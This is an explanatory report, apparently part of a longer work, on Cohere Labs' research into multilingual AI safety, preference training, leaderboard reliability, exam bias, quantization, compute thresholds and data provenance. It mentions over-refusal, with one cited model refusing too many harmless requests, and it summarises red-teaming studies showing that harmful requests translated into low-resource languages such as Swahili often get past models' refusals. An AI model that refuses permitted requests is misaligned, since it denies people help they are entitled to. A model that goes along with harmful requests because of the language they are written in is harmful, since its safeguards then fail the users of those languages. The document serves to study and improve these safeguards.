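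An outside test casts some doubt on Tiny Aya's balance across languages. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared it with other models of up to 9 billion parameters and found that it leaned strongly towards the best-resourced languages and did worse than expected in the rest. Some of those models are nearly three times its size, and the test measured language ability rather than safety. The result is still awkward for a model meant mainly to serve neglected languages.

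### Global and local harms

The lab ran its most thorough safety experiment between the releases of Aya 23 and Aya Expanse. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino to write about 900 red-teaming prompts in each language. The speakers also translated each prompt into English and labelled its harm as global or local.

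People anywhere would recognise a global harm, such as a request for help with suicide. Recognising a local harm takes some knowledge of a culture or its history. In one Filipino prompt, the writer asked why the Badjao shouldn't get an education. This is worse than it may look to an outsider, because the Badjao are an indigenous people whom the Philippine education system has left out. Of the 7,419 prompts, 34% were local, but the share ranged from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. The writers probably drew the line between global and local harms in different places.

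For training, the researchers took 100 prompts per language, half global and half local, and had Command R+ write variations. Command R+ and Aya 23 35B each answered them, and GPT-4 picked the better answer. (The lab needed a special exception because Cohere's terms forbid using its models' output to train other models.) The researchers mixed the resulting 5,457 safety examples with 30,000 general ones and trained an early version of Aya 23 8B on the mix in six of the eight languages, leaving out Serbian and Filipino because Aya 23 doesn't support them.

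They compared two main methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the preferred answer in each pair. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses the rejected answer. For a request x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, DPO minimises:

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, and π₀ is that probability before this training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

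| Training | Harmful answers, rated by GPT-4 | Harmful answers, rated by native speakers | Wins against the original model on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 57% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11% | 26% | 67% |
| DPO alone | 22% | 38% | 48% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 14% | 31% | 71% |

Aakanksha and colleagues preferred the combination, which gave the best general answers, although supervised fine-tuning alone was slightly safer. Both methods made the model safer and better at open-ended questions, so safety training doesn't have to make a model less useful. However, the original model was still the best at translation.

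The native speakers rated about twice as many answers harmful as GPT-4 did. Aakanksha and colleagues call the agreement between the two high, at 67–82%, but that is hard to reconcile with such a large gap. GPT-4 had also chosen the preferred answers for training, so its ratings may make the result look better than it was. By the native speakers' ratings, the combination still cut harmful answers by almost half, but nearly a third of answers remained harmful. That would be far too many for a public chatbot, even allowing for prompts that people wrote to cause trouble.

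As rated by GPT-4, the combination cut harmful answers to the original prompts by 79% in Arabic and 72% in Hindi but only 32% in French, where local harms increased. The researchers could not explain the French result.

The oddest finding was that training a model on only local safety examples reduced harmful answers more than training it on both local and global ones. With only local examples, harmful answers fell by 78% on global prompts and 71% on local ones. With both kinds, they fell by 64% and 60%. Perhaps the local examples are subtler and teach a broader idea of harm. But this was one experiment on one small model, and GPT-4 may be a poor judge of local prompts, as Aakanksha and colleagues acknowledge.

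All six languages also have a great deal of text online. *The Language Barrier* (2024), an outside study, tried supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in low-resource languages, which have little text for a model to learn from, and found little or no improvement. The two results are compatible if safety training works only in languages a model already handles reasonably well.

### Simpler preference training

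DPO became popular partly because the standard alternative, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), took a lot of computing power and was difficult to tune. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that developers could keep using reinforcement learning without most of PPO's components.

In this kind of training, people first compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting into nonsense that happens to score well:

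R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where r is the reward model's score.

PPO comes from settings such as games, where an agent starts untrained and one bad update can ruin it. PPO therefore limits the size of each update. It also trains an extra model, the critic, to estimate how well each unfinished answer will turn out, which can mean holding four models in memory at once. A language model that can already write sensible answers seldom needs the limit on updates. In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, the limit applied less than 5% of the time, and removing it did no harm. They also saw little point in estimating the value of unfinished answers, because the reward model scores only finished ones.

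They went back to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, and treated the whole answer as a single action. REINFORCE makes an answer more likely if its reward beats a baseline and less likely if it falls short. In the leave-one-out version, which other researchers had proposed in 2019, the model writes k answers to the same prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − [1 / (k − 1)] Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ

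The advantage Aᵢ sets the direction and strength of the update for answer i. The full update averages over the answers:

(1/k) Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ|x)

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. For the first answer, the average reward of the others is (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1/3, so its advantage is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. For the second, the average is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3, so its advantage is 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. The third answer has the same advantage as the second, and the fourth the same as the first, so the update favours the first and last answers. If all four had earned 1, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that prompt. Using the average of the other answers removes the need for a critic, but requires generating more answers.

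Ahmadian and colleagues tested the methods on summaries of Reddit posts and on conversations, using two open models, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B. They used GPT-4 to compare the results with reference answers.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Conversations, Pythia | Conversations, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, four answers | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE with a running-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
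| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

Leave-one-out won every comparison, but the 32-point lead over PPO in the last column looks suspiciously large. PPO's answers there averaged about 17 tokens, against 61 for leave-one-out, so the PPO run may have gone wrong. The ten-point lead on summaries is easier to believe. Nobody checked GPT-4's verdicts against human ones, and these tests were in English. Later in 2024 the lab used leave-one-out training on Aya 23 in 23 languages, and it again did better than DPO.

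### Choosing synthetic data

Preference training requires good example answers, and no single model writes the best ones in every language. In multilingual arbitrage, which the lab introduced in 2024, the developer chooses a teacher for each prompt from several models. One version collects answers from all of them and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Another uses less computing power by training a small program to predict the best teacher from the prompt alone. The lab reported improvements in win rate of up to 56.5% over relying on a single teacher, with the largest gains in the least-resourced languages, and it used the method for Aya Expanse. The method's main weakness is that the reward model may score answers inaccurately in the languages that need the most help.

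Active inheritance, also from 2024, selects training data for a particular property, such as low toxicity or varied vocabulary. A model trained on another model's output tends to take on its traits, including bad ones, so the developer generates several answers to each prompt, scores them for the chosen property, and trains only on the best. In the lab's experiments, this cut toxicity by up to 40%. The method can improve only properties the developer can measure, and tools for detecting toxicity are much better in English than in most other languages.

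### Where the problem stands

Other researchers have been slow to follow the lab's lead. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from the main computational-linguistics conferences between 2020 and 2024 for *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, a survey by Brown University and Cohere Labs. In 2024, 118 safety papers covered only English, and 35 covered other languages. Chinese, the second most studied language, had about a tenth as much research as English. Half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied.

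Yong and colleagues describe a widening gap between English and other languages in safety research. The gap did grow in number of papers, but other languages' share was just under a quarter in both 2023 and 2024. More worryingly, of 24 top-ranked models with published reports from companies, 20 supported many languages, but only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and red teaming.

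They also warn against relying on average scores alone. In one earlier test, an open model called Vicuna averaged 69 out of 100 for harmlessness but scored 18 in Bengali. A developer who looked only at the average could release the model in Bangladesh without noticing the low Bengali score.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) tested 14 recent models in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, but none of Cohere's. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a model refused everything, 12 of the models scored an average of 0.03 lower across all four languages than in English alone. The four-language score includes English, so the drop in the other three languages was about 0.04. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell by 0.16 on the same basis, while three models did slightly better outside English. The two top scorers, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, showed no drop, but only because filters blocked every prompt before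 it reached the model. Their results are good evidence for filters but don't show what the models would do without them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as Aya has to supply their own filter.

The other tested languages all have plenty of training data. *Minionese* covers 18 languages, including several with very little training data, and the results for Aya Expanse are much worse. Ifebi and colleagues gave it 385 harmful requests in each language, worded in several ways. In the nine best-resourced languages, it refused most requests in 75% of the test conditions. In Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, it did so in only 31%. When the requests were simply translated into Swahili, it failed to refuse 95% of them.

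The figures for the five lowest-resource languages are confusing. Aya Expanse answered about 35% of the plainly translated requests, compared with nearly 80% for Llama, yet Ifebi and colleagues also class it as compliant in 95% of conditions in those languages. They counted any response other than a refusal as a failure, so a muddled, useless answer counts as much as a useful one.

Swahili isn't one of Aya Expanse's 23 languages, but users can still type in it, and Yong and colleagues recommend that developers warn people about languages in which a model has had no safety training.

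Models don't always need to refuse more requests. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) tested two small models in 11 languages besides English. Llama 3.1 8B refused too few harmful requests, but Qwen2.5 7B refused too many harmless ones. Cohere's own Framework also treats refusing harmless requests as a harm.

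There is less evidence on catastrophic misuse. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, says researchers need to do more work on how cultural blind spots affect chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks. African languages are another gap in the research. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) criticizes earlier reviews for grouping them together as "low-resource" instead of studying them separately. The newest multilingual safety paper on Cohere Labs' *Research Papers* page, *AFRIGUARD* (October 2026), is about refusals in African languages, almost none of which Aya Expanse supports.

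## What has the lab found wrong with the ways AI models are measured?

An average safety score can hide a language in which a model is unsafe, and other popular measures of AI models can also mislead people. Cohere Labs has criticised the best-known ranking of chatbots, a standard exam, the tests developers run after compressing a model, and the use of computing power as a measure of risk. Its criticisms were usually well founded, but it probably overstated how much companies could inflate their scores on the chatbot ranking, where Cohere itself competes.

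### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as an academic project, became LMArena, and is now a company called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena then uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also common in sports, to turn the votes into scores. If Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the scores of two models, the chance that voters prefer model i is:

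P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^[(Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400])

A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead wins only 51.4%. Because the method fits all the scores together, it can compare two models that have never been matched against each other, as long as they have opponents in common. The leading models have similar scores, so a small error can move one of them several places in the ranking.

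AI companies advertise their leaderboard positions and also pay Arena for evaluations. The evaluation service had reached US$100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

### The Leaderboard Illusion

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected 5,800 contests from the site in early 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. Meta appeared to be testing 27 unreleased variants shortly before it launched Llama 4, and Google was testing ten. They found no unreleased variants from academic labs. A company could see all its variants' scores, release the best variant and leave the other scores unpublished.

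Choosing the best score helps a company even if its variants are equally good. Suppose that ten variants all deserve a score of 1,200, and that random differences in the votes give each measured score an error with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest of ten such errors is 1.54 standard deviations above zero:

1,200 + 1.54 × 10 ≈ 1,215

The published score would be about 15 points too high. With two variants it would be about 6 points too high, and with 27 about 20. Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real inflation is usually smaller. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate that 27 related variants would need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the 27 are.

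The lab tried this on the real leaderboard. It submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Because the copies were identical, that gap can only be luck. Two different versions of Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, though that gap may partly reflect a real difference in quality.

Companies also get data from the site, because Arena sends users' prompts to the models that answer them. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. To find out how much the data helps a model, they fine-tuned three versions of a small Cohere model on different amounts of it. They then compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

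| Share of Arena data in fine-tuning | Wins against Llama on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model improved a lot on questions like Arena's but not on the exam. This is a reasonable sign of overfitting, where a model adapts to a particular test without becoming more capable in general.

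The last complaint was about removals. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, though the site listed only 47 as retired. The mix of questions changes over time. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that leaves early therefore keeps a score based on old questions, which can also distort the scores of its former opponents. Arena had dropped about 88% of open models and 80% of proprietary ones, so the difference was fairly modest.

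### LMArena's reply

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, including vision models, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. The lab counts four on the main leaderboard, all for its experiments, and says Cohere had never tested privately before. LMArena did not dispute the count of Meta's variants.

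LMArena's best objection was to the size of the advantage. In the lab's simulation, private testing added as much as 100 points, but LMArena pointed out that this result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants' scores would differ. LMArena's own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points for the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. This is much more plausible, because the standard error with 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents is about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal variants would score about 14 points too high. The lab's paper is also inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

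*Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note that appears to be LMArena's, adds that the lab confused luck with real differences between variants. If one variant is better, a benchmark is supposed to find it. LMArena also said that the scores of the two identical Aya models were within the margin of error. That is true, but it doesn't answer the lab's complaint, since a company that can publish the luckier score benefits from the margin of error. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first replies on social media ignored the selective publication of scores.

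LMArena said that open models accounted for 40.9% of the leaderboard's activity, not the 8.8% it attributed to the lab. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the lab's own total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena acknowledged showing the best models more often, which it said made the site better for users. It also objected that the fine-tuning experiment used an AI judge and a fixed set of prompts instead of live human votes. This is a fair criticism, although results on Arena-Hard, which the site's organisers created, closely track the live rankings.

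LMArena agreed to list retired models publicly from June 15, 2025, and to mark a privately tested model's score as provisional until enough people had voted on it after release. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, it also promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, it promises only portions of the data. It still lets companies test multiple variants and shares the results with them privately. The lab had asked it to set a limit of perhaps three variants at a time and to publish every score permanently.

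Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that companies gain nothing from lucky private scores if the public score uses only votes cast after release. But companies can still release several near-copies of a model and hope that one gets lucky. In simulations based on Arena's data, a single extra copy moved some models up seven places or more. Hays and colleagues propose that each company rank its own models in advance, and that no model score higher than one its maker ranked above it. A company would then have to choose which copy to rank first before seeing the votes.

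Luck affects other leaderboards too. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, the top score was an estimated 0.9 points too high, which is more than the 0.8 points by which a new record typically beat the old one in 2025. Yang and Chen examined 394 leads between neighbouring models on another leaderboard and found 391 too small to be statistically meaningful, even without any hidden variants.

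Cohere had an obvious interest in the dispute. It had entered several Command and Aya models, and more exposure for open-weight models would have helped it. The lab began investigating after noticing that Aya Expanse appeared less often than proprietary rivals. Singh and colleagues, who included researchers at Princeton, Stanford and MIT, disclosed this interest. It is a good reason to distrust the 100-point figure, but it doesn't affect whether companies should be able to hide their worse scores.

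### An American exam in 42 languages

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law. Its questions are in English, but developers often translate them by machine to measure a model's ability in other languages. A model could be fluent in Yoruba and still fail a translated question about American history.

To find out how common such questions were, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, asked 200 people to review 2,850 questions, 50 from each subject. At least three reviewers marked whether answering each question required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect, and a label counted if at least half of them chose it.

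By this method, 28% of the questions were culturally sensitive. Among those with a culture label, 86.5% concerned Western culture, and among those with a region label, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Culturally sensitive questions made up 68% of the humanities questions but only about 3% of those in science, technology and mathematics. The 28% figure is only an approximation for MMLU as a whole, because the sample gave every subject equal weight and the full exam does not.

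The researchers then tested 14 models and compared their rankings on the whole sample with their rankings on each type of question. There were an average of 3.4 rank changes on the culturally neutral questions and 5.7 on the culturally sensitive ones. The lab took this as evidence that culture affects which model looks best.

Culture probably does affect the rankings, but the comparison exaggerates its effect. Neutral questions made up 72% of the whole sample, so the ranking on those questions was bound to resemble the overall ranking. The sample also had only about 800 sensitive questions, against more than 2,000 neutral ones, so chance had a larger effect on the sensitive scores. Some of the extra movement in the rankings would have occurred even if culture made no difference.

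The lab's recommendation to report the two scores separately is still sensible. The lab released a version of the exam in 42 languages with the questions labelled. People translated or corrected the text in 25 of the languages, and 16 rely on machine translation alone.

### What automatic tests miss after compression

Command A fits on two GPUs only if each parameter takes up one byte instead of the usual two. Storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory is called quantization. In a simple version, the software divides each weight w by a scale s, rounds the result to a whole number and later multiplies it by s again:

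ŵ = s × round(w / s)

With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.27 becomes 0.3. Four bits can represent only 16 whole numbers, so the software usually chooses a separate scale for each small group of weights to reduce errors. A model with 103 billion parameters needs about 206 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only about 52 gigabytes at four.

*How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024), by Kelly Marchisio and colleagues at Cohere, tested how compression affects four models in up to 23 languages. Automatic tests showed an average loss of only 0.3% in French and 1.7% in Japanese, but human raters judging answers to realistic prompts reported a 16% drop in Japanese and a similar one in French. Performance generally fell more in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet.

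The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the automatic tests mostly count correct answers, while the raters judged the quality of whole responses. But people who use a model at work read whole responses, and multiple-choice exams don't measure whether the model writes awkward Japanese.

An outside study, *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025), tested compressed versions of Llama 3.3 70B and found no greater harm to performance in other languages than in English. The study used automatic tests, and the paper acknowledges that native speakers might notice differences those tests missed.

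### Computing power as a measure of risk

Some laws use the computing power that went into training to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. For a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens, a common estimate of the total is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Above that threshold, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk.

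The EU threshold still applies in 2026. So does California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, part of a law on frontier AI that took effect on January 1. In 2025, the US government dropped two federal rules that also used 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's reporting requirement in January, and the Commerce Department abandoned a planned export rule in May.

Sara Hooker, then head of the lab, criticised this approach in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She mainly argued that the link between computing power and ability keeps changing. Better data and training methods let small new models beat much larger old ones. Developers can also improve a model after the main training run by giving it tools or more time to work through a problem, and the threshold doesn't count computation used to answer questions. No one can reliably predict how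 much training will produce a particular dangerous ability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker preferred thresholds that change over time and combine computing power with other measures.

Defenders of thresholds accept much of this. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), describe them as "one tool among many". A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training it, at almost no cost, whereas testing a model for dangerous abilities is slow and expensive. On this view, regulators should use compute to decide which models to test first, and use the tests to judge the risk.

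This is a good answer as long as regulators don't assume that every model below the threshold is safe. The EU law allows for mistakes in both directions, since the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses none. Hooker was still right that fixed numbers become outdated. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and a filter that catches so many will save regulators less work.

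Hooker's position did not obviously serve Cohere, since smaller developers are the most likely to fall below a compute threshold. Cohere's Framework doesn't use the usual alternative either, which is to set limits based on what a model can do.

### Where training data comes from

The lab also contributed to the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers who trace where training data comes from and what conditions are attached to it. Hooker co-authored the group's two best-known audits.

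For *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Shayne Longpre and colleagues checked the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time, and the licences they did list were wrong more than 50% of the time. A developer who trusted those listings could use a dataset commercially when its creator had allowed only research.

*Consent in Crisis* (2024) covered about 14,000 web domains that supply major training datasets. Many sites use a file called robots.txt to ask automated crawlers to stay away from some or all pages. In a single year, sites used it to put about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used dataset, completely off limits. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the figure was more than 28%. When restrictions in sites' terms of service are counted, about 45% of C4 was off limits to some degree. Sites' terms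 of service and robots.txt files often contradicted each other, and crawlers can ignore robots.txt.

Such restrictions matter to Cohere because of the news publishers' lawsuit. But even a developer that wants to respect owners' wishes may have trouble finding out what they are. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), an audit of a large image dataset, looked for refusals in places such as copyright notices, watermarks and metadata. Checking each place found a largely different set of images, so a developer that checked only one would miss most of the refusals.
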